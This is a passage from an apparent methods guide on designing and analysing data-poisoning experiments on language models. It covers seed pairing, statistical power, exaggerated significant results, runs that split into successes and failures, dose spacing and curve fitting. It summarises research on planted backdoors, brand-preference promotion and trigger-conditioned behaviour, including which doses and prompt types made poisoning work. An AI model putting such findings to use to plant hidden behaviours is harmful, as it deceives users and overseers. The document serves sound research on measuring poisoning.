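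A change in which of two brands a model picks is even harder to detect, because each answer is only a yes or a no. If planted text raises the probability of picking the promoted brand from 50% to 80% on one prompt, an exact test on five clean and five poisoned answers would detect the shift about 7% of the time. Even repeating the prompt a thousand times would show only that those two particular models differ.

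### Sharing seeds between clean and poisoned runs

A team can give each poisoned run the same seed as one of the clean runs and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two scores correlate at ρ across seeds, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated shift by 1 − ρ. With a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 3-point shift takes 18 pairs if ρ is 0, 10 if it is 0.5 and 4 if it is 0.9. At zero correlation, pairing needs one more run per arm than an unpaired comparison, because the t-test estimates the noise from half as many independent values.

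*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* gives a promising example of pairing runs by seed. It tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model, and repeated the main 3-billion-parameter comparison with three seeds. Without the warm-up, the average benchmark scores were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, a range of 0.5 points. The warm-up raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a range of 0.2. If the paired runs had varied independently, the standard deviation of the gain would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

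Other scores from the same six models were less stable. The gains on a grammar test were −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points across the three pairs, so a single pair could have suggested either that the warm-up helped or that it hurt. On a test of recalling words from earlier in a text, the warm-up helped with two seeds and hurt with the third, and the paired differences varied slightly more than differences between unrelated runs would have. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, so the apparent benefit on the average score could also be partly luck.

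Most of the other evidence suggests the correlation is low. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the gap between paired agents had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is what unrelated runs with the same spreads would give. Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining seed hardly made two language models more alike.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested similar warm-ups on much smaller models, with three seeds for each of 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and artificial language. The warm-up helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt with all three in 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in 22. If warm-ups had no effect, all three seeds would still show a benefit in about 6 combinations by chance. The method therefore probably works in some settings, but three agreeing seeds are weak evidence about any particular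 one. These models processed 32 sequences per training step, compared with 512 in the larger study, whose researchers suggest that large batches made their results more stable.

Sharing seeds is worth doing because it requires no extra compute, but it may not reduce the number of runs needed. Planted documents should replace ordinary ones of the same length, in the same positions. If the planted text is inserted before shuffling or packing, two runs with the same seed may still process the rest of the data in different orders.

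### Several entity pairs in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran many separate experiments, including one on poisoning, in a single pretraining run. A preference study can similarly promote one entity from each of several unrelated pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The team should choose the promoted member of each pair by a coin toss. Some runs may happen to favour famous brands. If the planted text always promotes the more famous brand, this preference shifts every pair's score in the same direction and looks like an effect of the dose. If the promoted brand is chosen at random, the preference raises some scores and lowers others, so it tends to cancel in the average. In the earlier example with ten pairs, choosing at random reduces the between-run standard deviation of the average from 1.6 points to 0.9.

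The coin tosses also allow a test for an effect within a single run. The team subtracts the clean scores, calculates the average shift towards the promoted members, and then recalculates it for every other way the coins could have landed. If the planted text does nothing, the real tosses are no more likely than any other set to give an extreme average. Ten pairs give 1,024 possible sets, so the two-sided p-value can be as low as 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

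Randomly choosing which texts to plant within a single run makes each text a separate test of the effect of planting in that run, so treating the texts as separate tests doesn't repeat the mistake of counting prompts as runs. A different seed might produce a model that absorbs more of the planted text, however, so a study still needs several runs to estimate the average effect over seeds.

### Mirrored runs and shared controls

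Comparing runs that promote brand A with runs that promote its rival, brand B, also reduces the number of runs needed. If the planted text produces equal shifts toward either brand, the two groups differ by twice the shift. Detecting a 3-point shift with a standard deviation of 3 points then takes 6 runs per arm, or 12 in total, instead of 34 with clean controls.

Without clean runs, however, the team can't tell whether the two directions work equally well. A difference of 6 points could mean 3 points each way, or 5 points for an obscure brand and 1 for a famous one that the model already favours. Planted text that names only the promoted brand also changes how often each name appears, and mirroring doubles the effect of that change along with the effect of the praise. A few clean controls would show how well each direction works, and naming both brands in every planted document would largely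 remove the difference in name frequency.

When several doses share the same clean controls, the control arm should be larger than the others. With k doses, the comparisons are most precise when the control arm has about √k times as many runs as each dose. For example, suppose there are four doses, 30 runs in total and a standard deviation of 3 points. Six runs in each of the five arms give each dose's shift from the controls a standard error of 1.73 points, while ten controls and five runs per dose reduce it to 1.64. The extra controls also give a better estimate of how much clean models vary, but the team still needs to correct for testing four doses at once.

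### Why significant results from weak studies are too large

An underpowered study often misses a real shift. When it does find one, it usually overestimates its size, because only an estimate well above the true value can reach significance. Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. A significant estimate in the wrong direction is a Type S (sign) error.

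A short simulation shows the effect. This Python code runs 100,000 imaginary studies, each with three clean and three poisoned runs, a standard deviation of 3 points and a true shift of 3:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
clean = rng.normal(50, 3, (100_000, 3))
poisoned = rng.normal(53, 3, (100_000, 3))
shift = poisoned.mean(axis=1) - clean.mean(axis=1)
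significant = ttest_ind(poisoned, clean, axis=1).pvalue < 0.05
print(significant.mean(), abs(shift[significant]).mean())
```

The two printed numbers are the power and the average size of the significant estimates. Their approximate values for different shifts and numbers of runs are below.

| True shift | Runs per arm | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
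| 3 points | 3 | 16% | 5.8 points | 1.9 |
| 3 points | 5 | 29% | 5.0 points | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 10 | 56% | 3.9 points | 1.3 |
| 3 points | 17 | 81% | 3.3 points | 1.1 |
| 1 point | 3 | 6% | 4.8 points | 4.8 |

In the last row, about 18% of the significant results also have the wrong sign. The ratio can be even higher. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors*, significant estimates averaged about eight times the true effect.

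An overestimated effect can make the next study too small. Suppose a study with three runs per arm reports a significant 5.8-point shift, and another team plans a replication to detect a shift of that size, which calls for six runs per arm. If the true shift is 3 points, the replication has only about 35% power. It will probably fail, and the failure may look like evidence that the original effect was false.

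In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman recommends these calculations to others but would not typically use them directly, because he is reluctant to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, because Gelman and Carlin had originally urged researchers to do such calculations both before and after collecting data. The disagreement matters little for someone planning a poisoning study, because exaggeration comes from selecting the significant results. A team can avoid adding to it by reporting the estimate and confidence interval for every dose, whether or not the result is significant.

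### When only one run per dose is affordable

Two single runs have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 (about 2.77) between-run standard deviations to exceed the difference that seeds alone would usually produce. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses this rule to set minimum differences between speech models. For a standard deviation of 3 points, the minimum is 8.3 points. A true shift of exactly 8.3 points would produce a significant difference only half the time. For 80% power, the true shift has to be about 11.9 points.

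The rule requires a standard deviation estimated elsewhere, and uncertainty in that estimate raises the threshold. If the estimate comes from six other runs, the multiplier is 3.64 instead of 2.77, which raises the threshold to 10.9 points. An estimate from smaller models adds an error that no multiplier accounts for.

A team with only one poisoned model per dose can still say that this model scored higher than one clean model on its prompts, with a confidence interval for the choice of prompts. If it has several clean runs, it can also say whether the poisoned score lies outside their usual range. It can't estimate the average effect of that dose, or conclude that one dose works better than another because its model scored a few points higher.

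Kirouane and Petrocheilos accepted a 6.9-point effect of one training recipe because it came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models, with a p-value of 0.0008. They reported another 6.9-point difference, which came from a single run, without interpreting it.

If a team can afford repeated runs only for small models, it can use most of its seeds there and train one or two large models to see whether the result looks similar. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows roughly this plan in one set of experiments, with three to five seeds per size for models up to 64 million parameters and one to three for larger ones. Its methods section also lists which results rest on a single run, so that readers can give them less weight. For a single large run, the best use of the money is probably to promote several entity pairs, with the direction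 chosen at random for each, because this at least allows a valid test of whether the planted text had any effect on that model.

All these calculations assume that runs at the same dose scatter around one average. If the preference appears in some runs and not at all in others, counting the runs where it appears may be more informative than averaging scores, and the number of runs needed will be different.

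## When runs at the same dose split into successes and failures

An average and a standard deviation can mislead when some runs learn the planted behaviour and others don't. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor at a dose of 0.1% and trained each model with three seeds. After pretraining, their 4-billion-parameter models showed the planted behaviour on an average of 30.2% of test prompts. The lowest run scored 1.3% and the highest 85.0%, so the third must have scored about 4%. No run was close to the average, and the standard deviation was about 47 points.

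Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers showed the behaviour. By the share of individual answers that showed it, the same three runs scored 0.0%, about 0.2% and 11.2%. The split also disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, when all three runs scored between 83.8% and 97.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low scores after pretraining to the test's chat format, which the models hadn't yet learned. A team that finds two groups of runs should therefore check whether the split persists under another scoring rule and at a later stage of training.

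### What the average costs

Suppose a dose raises the preference score by 12 points in a third of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average shift is 4 points, which is not the expected shift in either group. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points among clean runs and within each group of poisoned runs, the standard deviation across all poisoned runs is 6 points. Detecting the difference between the clean and poisoned averages with 80% power would take about 20 runs per arm.

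Examining runs individually is much more efficient here. A typical successful run would score six standard deviations of the clean runs above the clean average, and four poisoned runs have an 80% chance of including at least one success. The team still needs enough clean runs to know the usual range of clean scores.

Converting scores to "shifted" or "not shifted" loses little information when the cutoff falls in a gap between two groups of scores. The team should set the cutoff from clean runs before looking at the poisoned ones.

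### Eighty runs at each dose

The best evidence that runs can split into successes and failures comes from research on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that some seeds learn such an ability and others don't, and that the share of successful seeds changes gradually with model size. A researcher who trains one model per size would then see a jump wherever the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds. Other researchers attribute the jumps to a minimum model size needed to learn the ability, or to scores that give no credit for partial progress.

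In one experiment, they varied the share of task data, which acts as a dose. Pretraining 80 models from scratch for each mixture would have cost too much, so they started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and randomised the weights of its final attention layer and output layer. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 random initialisations for each mixture.

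| Share of MMLU data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing among four options gives 25%, and the runs near 0% fell below that because they had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. Success in this experiment therefore mostly means giving a valid answer, and only the runs clearly above 25% had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. With a model three times as large, every run trained on 10% MMLU data reached about 25% or more, and the two clusters appeared at lower shares of MMLU data.

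In a second experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The example questions fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other, and they varied the share favouring the correct one. At a share of 10%, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Individual runs scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when the share was 100%, so raising a dose doesn't necessarily eliminate failures.

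The average across runs can even fall while successful runs improve. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. Over part of the range of widths, wider models had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, but the average among successful runs kept rising. A dip in a dose–response curve could have the same cause. Reporting the share of successful runs alongside their average score would reveal it.

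All of these experiments concern ordinary task learning. In the MMLU experiment, the runs also shared most of their starting weights, and even the lowest dose was 50 times the 0.1% that Graf and colleagues used. The results show that the share of relevant data can change the probability of success, but not what that probability is for planted text.

### Testing for two clusters

Runs can appear to form clusters by chance. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the cumulative distribution of the observed scores (the share of runs at or below each score) with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value comes from comparing this dip with the dips of same-sized samples from a single-peaked reference distribution, usually a uniform one.

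For the mixture with 10% MMLU data, the p-value was below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the distribution has more than one peak, but the test doesn't show how many peaks there are or which runs belong to each.

The test for two peaks needs many runs. Three scores can never provide evidence of two peaks, because a distribution with one peak near the two closest scores and a long tail reaching the third will always fit them. One success among ten runs has the same problem, since it looks like an outlier.

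The researchers applied the test to the loss, which depends on the probability of the correct answer and changes continuously. Accuracy might have produced two clusters artificially by turning small differences in probability into right and wrong answers, but the clusters also appeared in the loss. With 5% MMLU data, even runs that all had very low accuracy formed clusters when compared by loss. A poisoning study can make the same check by plotting log-probability differences as well as the percentage of prompts won.

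The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. A team may therefore be unable to recognise failures from their loss curves, although it could recognise the two unstable runs in PolyPythias that way. It shouldn't exclude such failures, because a run that trains normally but doesn't acquire the planted preference is part of the result.

### Sudden changes within a run

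Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied why one run can learn something from the same data when another doesn't. They tested the 50 PolyPythias runs on simple abilities such as copying a string or continuing a numbered list, using one prompt for each. They counted an ability as learned when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

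Some of the smallest models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, which determine how much a model uses each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Each of a model's many attention heads has its own pattern. The researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the ability, which suggests that learning the patterns had been the obstacle.

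If the same thing happens with planted preferences, some failed runs might succeed with more training. The success rate at a given dose would then depend on when training stops. Baherwani and colleagues also found that performance on different prompts for the same task can change at different times, so an average over many prompts could rise smoothly even if performance on each prompt changes abruptly. However, their models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and their tasks are simple. A model that can already compare two brands may not need any new attention pattern to prefer one of them.

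The experiments in *Layer of Truth* are closer to poisoning. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 subjects and varied the share that were false. The models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases when 10% of statements were false, 27–33% when half were false, and more than 55% when 90% or all were false. During a run, the rate at which models preferred false answers often stayed level for a long time and then rose quickly. When all the statements were false, a visible change came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

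These steps are weaker evidence of sudden learning than they seem. The researchers scored only the sign of the log-probability difference, so a gradual change in that difference could make the rate jump, especially if many questions started with similar differences. The study also reports no repeated seeds, and its statistical tests compare checkpoints with a baseline. It therefore can't show whether training at the same dose produces a false belief with some seeds but not others.

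### Estimating a probability of success

When runs split into successes and failures, the main outcome at each dose becomes the probability that a new run succeeds. Each run then provides only one binary observation, however many prompts its model answers.

If the true probability is *p*, three independent runs all succeed with probability *p*³. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so its lower limit is the value at which three successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

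p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 71%, the solution to (1 − p)³ = 0.025. Two successes and one failure are compatible with rates from about 9% to 99%. Souly and colleagues used three seeds per combination, so this uncertainty limits what their results can show about a threshold dose.

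| Runs | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed | Highest plausible rate if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 36 | 90% | 10% |

With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs 36 successes in 36 runs to show that the success rate is above 90%, because 0.9³⁵ is still slightly above 0.025. If the team planned a one-sided test at the same level, 29 successes in 29 runs would be enough. If one run fails, the team needs 54 runs in total for the two-sided test.

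Even a very reliable effect can fail a test that requires 36 successes in 36 runs. The chance of passing is only 16% if the true success rate is 95%, and 70% if it is 99%. At a true rate of 99%, planning for 54 runs and allowing one failure raises the chance to about 90%. Few teams could pretrain that many models, so a claim that a dose works "reliably" will usually rest on small models or on fine-tuning.

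Comparing doses is also difficult with so few runs. Suppose all three runs fail at a low dose and all three succeed at a high one. If dose made no difference, there would be 20 equally likely ways to distribute the three successes among the six runs, and two of them would separate the doses completely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs at each dose, it would be 2/70, or about 0.03. Smaller differences require many more runs. Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 90% with 80% power takes about 24 runs per dose.

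### Whether small preference shifts split

A dose–response curve can be steep even when runs at the same dose have similar results. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained 70-million-parameter models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Accuracy on facts about these people was 0.8% when biographies made up 25% of the data, 27.5% at a share of 35%, and 58.1% at 45%. Results from the three seeds at each share were close, with a standard deviation of at most 3.1 points. If the 27.5% had been the average of one success and two failures, the standard deviation would have been about 47 points.

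But that accuracy averages over very many unrelated facts, which evens out differences between runs. Scores for a single planted preference could vary more.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) also provides direct evidence of gradual learning. Researchers inserted new facts into the training of OLMo-7B and tracked the log-probability of the correct answers. It rose immediately after each exposure, then fell partway back before the next one. A preference that builds up in this way should produce a shift of similar size in most runs. But the published curves average over many facts, which could hide abrupt changes for some facts.

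Small shifts probably grow smoothly with dose in most cases, since a model can become slightly more favourable to a brand without learning a new skill. None of these experiments tests this with many seeds and an untriggered preference. A small average shift can also come from a rare large effect. If one run in ten shifts by 30 points and the others don't shift at all, the average is 3 points, and there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will shift.

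Such a rare effect would raise the standard deviation from 3 points among clean runs to about 9.5 among poisoned runs. A less extreme split would matter less and might be impossible to see. Suppose half the poisoned runs shift by 6 points and the other half don't shift, again with a standard deviation of 3 points within each group. Two equal groups with bell-curve scores merge into a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Here they are exactly two apart, so even thousands of runs would show one broad peak. The usual comparison of averages would still work, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points for the poisoned runs.

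### Plotting every run

The most useful plot has dose on the horizontal axis and one dot for each run, including the clean ones. If the effect is smooth, the dots move up together as the dose increases. If runs split, one band stays at the level of the clean runs and another appears above it, with few dots in between. As the dose rises, more runs land in the upper band. A line through the averages would pass between the bands and rise more gradually than the change in any single run.

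Some results fit neither pattern. In Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, the three runs scored about 29%, 52% and 87% after fine-tuning. The scores vary widely, with no obvious gap, and more seeds could either fill in the range or reveal clusters.

Three runs per dose are too few to distinguish these patterns. At a dose where half of runs succeed, three runs will all succeed or all fail 25% of the time, while ten will do so only 0.2% of the time. A team that can't do ten runs at every dose could concentrate its extra runs at one intermediate dose, where a split is easiest to see. Plotting each run's score across its checkpoints would also help, because a run whose score begins to rise just before training ends may be a late success.

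## Choosing doses and fitting the curve

A plot of individual runs shows results only at the doses a team tested, so the team has to choose those doses, and the unit for comparing them, before training.

### Spacing and repeats

Researchers rarely know where an effect begins, so they usually multiply the dose by a constant factor at each step. Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose of their gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps from 0.1% of the pretraining data. The backdoor was clearly effective at doses of 0.001% and above, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Most of the rise must have happened below 0.01%, where tenfold steps show little of its shape. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of poisoning tests, covered doses from 0.01% to 5% and tracked how often a model mentioned a promoted name.

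Doses spaced tenfold apart can miss a steep rise altogether. On a moderately steep S-shaped curve, the dose that gives 90% of the full effect may be only nine times the dose that gives 10%. Spacing doses about threefold apart (0.001%, 0.003%, 0.01% and so on) would put one or two of them inside that range.

With a fixed number of runs, testing more doses leaves fewer repeats of each, but little precision is lost if the team fits one curve to all the runs. Suppose 15 poisoned runs cover a hundredfold range of doses, the between-run standard deviation is 3 points, and the score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in dose. Three doses with five runs each estimate that slope with a standard error of 0.95 points. Five doses with three runs each raise the standard error to 1.10 points, but they can also reveal a bend that three doses would miss. The square-root rule for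 shared controls adds seven clean runs to the five-dose design, for a total of 22. The team still needs repeats at each dose to tell noise from a badly chosen curve.

### Number of documents or share of the data

In a corpus of fixed size, doubling the number of planted documents also doubles their share, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Souly and colleagues separated them by training their two smallest models on half, one and two times the usual amount of data. This let them test the same number of planted documents across a fourfold range of shares in models of the same size. The number of planted documents determined whether the backdoor worked, and their share made little difference.

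*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 on data meant to make it mention Catholicism. A set with 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. That comparison alone would also fit a plateau, where extra planted examples no longer help. The more informative test keeps the number of planted examples constant and changes their share of the data.

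The kind of text can matter more than either unit. In the same study, 5,000 planted examples with very open-ended prompts led the model to mention Catholicism in more than 50% of answers, while 5,000 with moderately open-ended prompts left the rate below 20%. Timing matters too, since Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more planted documents when they packed them densely into a few batches. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text.

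A small design that varies both units might look like this:

| | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 documents | share *s* | share *s*/4 |
| 400 documents | share 4*s* | share *s* |

If only the number of documents matters, both corpora will show the same shift within each row. If only the share matters, 100 documents in the small corpus will have the same effect as 400 in the large one. Each corpus size needs its own clean controls, because models train for longer on the larger corpus. With five runs in each cell, five clean runs per corpus and a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference in shift between the two corpora has a standard error of 2.3 points. Two-thirds of its variance comes from the clean runs, so any extra runs should be clean ones first.

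### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, varied the number and share of planted examples separately and found that neither alone predicts the result. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, wrote the planted lists, and every planted prompt contained the name Michael. After training on 5,000 planted examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

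They explain this with a simple regression model. In the planted examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples show the task without the name. The predicted share of the German-speaking behaviour that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n(planted) + c/(a + q × n(clean))),

where the two *n*s are numbers of examples, *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, and *a* and *c* are constants that keep the model close to its original state. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and *q* = 1, 5,000 planted examples give 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

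Some of the experiments suggest that adding clean data eventually weakens the effect of a fixed number of planted examples, which cannot happen in this formula. The next table shows results for 500 planted examples, with two runs per row. Each rate is the highest the run reached during training.

| Clean examples | Average planted examples per batch | German answers in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 10%, 24% |
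| 50,000 | 1.3 | 16%, 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0%, 2% |

The rate seems to fall once the average batch contains less than one planted example, but the third row is weak evidence for this. Clarke and colleagues trained that combination six more times for two other comparisons. Three of those runs averaged 21.3%, and the other three scored 30%, 0% and 0%. All eight runs average 12.5%, not far below the 16.5% average of the first two rows. The main evidence for a fall is therefore the last row. Among the five runs with 100,000 clean examples that have individual results, three scored 0%, so there is a 30% chance that two picked at random would both score 0%.

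Other experiments also suggest that batch size matters, but they don't support a simple rule. With 500 planted and 100,000 clean examples, all nine runs with smaller batches scored 0%. But with 1,500 planted examples, every run scored at least 42%, even when 400,000 clean examples reduced the average to 0.48 planted examples per batch.

Part of the result has already replicated. Two separate sets of three runs with 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean examples ended at averages of 72.0% and 76.7%, while training on the planted examples alone for as many steps gave 0%. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the planted share, the rate rose and then fell in both sets of runs, but the peak was less stable. The first set peaked at 58.7% with a planted share of 30%. The second set, which used newly generated data and a slightly different training setting, averaged 36.7% at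 that share and peaked at 46.0% with a share of 35%. Ten new seeds at 50,000 and at 200,000 clean examples would test the apparent weakening with 500 planted examples much better than two would.

Changing only the seed would not capture every source of variation. In a related experiment on harmful answers, the three runs at each share used the same training examples and differed only in their seeds, so the spread between them doesn't include the effect of which examples were selected. To make a claim about a dose in general, researchers would need to select new examples for each run.

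These results may not apply to untriggered preferences. When Clarke and colleagues removed the name from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Still, a team should plot the average at each dose before fitting a curve that can only rise.

### What each curve assumes near zero

Three curves cover most cases. In each, *d* is the dose.

- **Linear:** shift = *b* × *d*. Every planted document adds the same amount.
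- **Power law:** shift = *C* × *d*^*a*. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope *a*. If *a* is below 1, the first documents have the largest effect. If *a* is above 1, the first documents do almost nothing.
- **Logistic in log dose:** shift = *M* / (1 + (*m*/*d*)^*h*). The shift rises in an S shape to a maximum *M* and reaches half of it at dose *m*. A larger *h* makes the rise steeper.

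At very low doses, the logistic curve is itself a power law with exponent *h*. None of the three curves has a dose below which the effect is exactly zero, which matters when estimating a threshold dose.

The table shows how far apart the curves can be when they all give a 10-point shift at a dose of 0.1%. The power law has an exponent of 0.5. The logistic curve has a maximum of 12 points, a midpoint of 0.02% and *h* = 1.

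| Dose | Linear | Power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 32 | 11.8 |

At a dose of 0.001%, all the predictions are within a point of each other, and no practical number of runs could distinguish them, whereas a few runs would be enough at 1%. A high dose is therefore worth including even if no attacker could plant that much text, because it shows whether the curve levels off. It can't show the shape near zero, though, because a different curve might apply there.

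### Fitting the curve to runs

The simplest sound method gives each run one score, includes the clean runs at dose zero, and estimates the clean level together with the curve. In Python, with doses in percent:

```python
from scipy.optimize import curve_fit

def logistic(dose, clean, top, mid, steep):
    return clean + top * dose**steep / (dose**steep + mid**steep)

fit, cov = curve_fit(logistic, dose, score, p0=[52, 15, 0.01, 1],
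                     bounds=([0, -50, 1e-5, 0.2], [100, 50, 1, 5]))
```

Here `dose` and `score` are arrays with one entry per run. The fit estimates the clean level along with the other parameters, so uncertainty in the clean level carries over into the other estimates. It doesn't take the logarithm of the dose or the shift, so it can handle zero doses and negative shifts. It assumes that runs vary equally at every dose. If they don't, the team can use the `sigma` argument to give noisier doses less weight.

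This curve has four unknowns, so testing its fit requires at least five different doses, including zero. Repeated runs let the team compare how far the average at each dose lies from the curve with how far individual runs lie from their dose's average. In the 22-run design above, the first measure has two degrees of freedom and the second has 16. If the first variance is more than 3.6 times the second, the curve fits worse than noise would explain at the 5% level.

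### How noise bends a curve

**Errors in a shared control.** If every dose is compared with the same clean run, and that run scores low by chance, all the measured effects are too large by the same amount. Suppose three doses, each ten times the last, have true effects of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. These are proportional to dose, so their slope on a log-log plot is 1. If the control scores 0.005 too low, the measured effects are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.105, and the fitted slope is 0.62. If it scores 0.005 too high, the smallest measured effect is negative and has no logarithm, and the other two give a slope of 1.28.

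More poisoned runs don't correct an error in the clean score, and the points may lie close to a smooth line despite it. In Graf and colleagues' largest fine-tuned model, the three doses gave shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.7 points, all measured from one clean score of 51.3%. If that score was 2 points too low by chance, the shifts should have been 0.3, 1.3 and 0.7 points. The apparent plateau at a low dose could therefore partly reflect an error in the control.

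**Dropping negative shifts.** Negative numbers have no logarithm, so researchers who plot shifts on a log scale may leave them out. Suppose the true shifts at two doses ten times apart are 1 and 10 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The estimate of the smaller shift will be negative 31% of the time. The remaining estimates average 2.0 points, twice the true value. Their geometric mean is less distorted, at about 1.4 points, but the log-log slope still falls from 1 to about 0.84. Replacing negative estimates with a tiny positive number makes the slope too steep instead. If the smaller shift is replaced with 0.01 points, the slope becomes 3.

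**Averaging across seeds can hide jumps in individual runs.** Suppose the score jumps by 20 points once the dose passes a threshold that differs between seeds. If the threshold's logarithm is normally distributed around 0.01%, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the average shift is 0.5 points at a dose of 0.001%, 3.0 at 0.003%, 10 at 0.01%, 17 at 0.03% and 19.5 at 0.1%. A logistic curve fits these averages well, so the response looks gradual, even though every run has shifted by either 0 or 20 points.

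Some pipelines decide at random whether to include each document, so the dose varies between runs. If the expected number of planted documents is 100, the actual number has a standard deviation of about √100 = 10, or 10% of the expected dose. With an expected number of 10, the standard deviation is 32%, and 95% of runs will contain between 4 and 17 planted documents.

If the effect is proportional to dose, random variation in the number of poisoned documents adds noise without biasing the slope. At an expected 10 documents, a 3-point shift would vary by about 0.9 points, which is small compared with a between-run standard deviation of 3 points. If the response is curved, the variation also changes the average effect. For example, if the effect grows with the square of the dose, random counts raise the average by 10% at an expected 10 documents, but by only 1% at 100. The team can avoid the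 problem by planting an exact number of documents or recording how many each run received.

Even when the total number of poisoned documents is fixed, the number a model has seen partway through training varies. Souly and colleagues placed theirs at random, so models with 250 poisoned documents had seen 125 on average by the halfway point, with a standard deviation of about 8. A dose–response curve built from intermediate checkpoints should use the actual number seen by each checkpoint.

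### A power law for damage to ordinary text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, fitted a power law to a different outcome, the damage that planted text does to a model's predictions of clean text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and calculated

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

One study trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with planted conversations that ended in gibberish or French. It used larger doses than most backdoor studies to measure general damage. Δ grew approximately as *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the planted share of tokens, and the exponent *a* was usually not a whole number.

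Each point appears to come from one poisoned model and one clean baseline of the same size, token budget and training schedule. The appendices describe a fixed seed for placing the planted text but mention no repeated runs. The fit pools checkpoints within 15% of a target number of tokens, which adds points to the plot without adding runs. The baseline doesn't depend on the dose, so a single clean run could be the baseline for every point on a curve.

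The researchers find a fractional exponent surprising because a smooth model should give an exponent of 2. Imagine a model with one adjustable number, θ. Its clean loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and its loss on planted text is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2,

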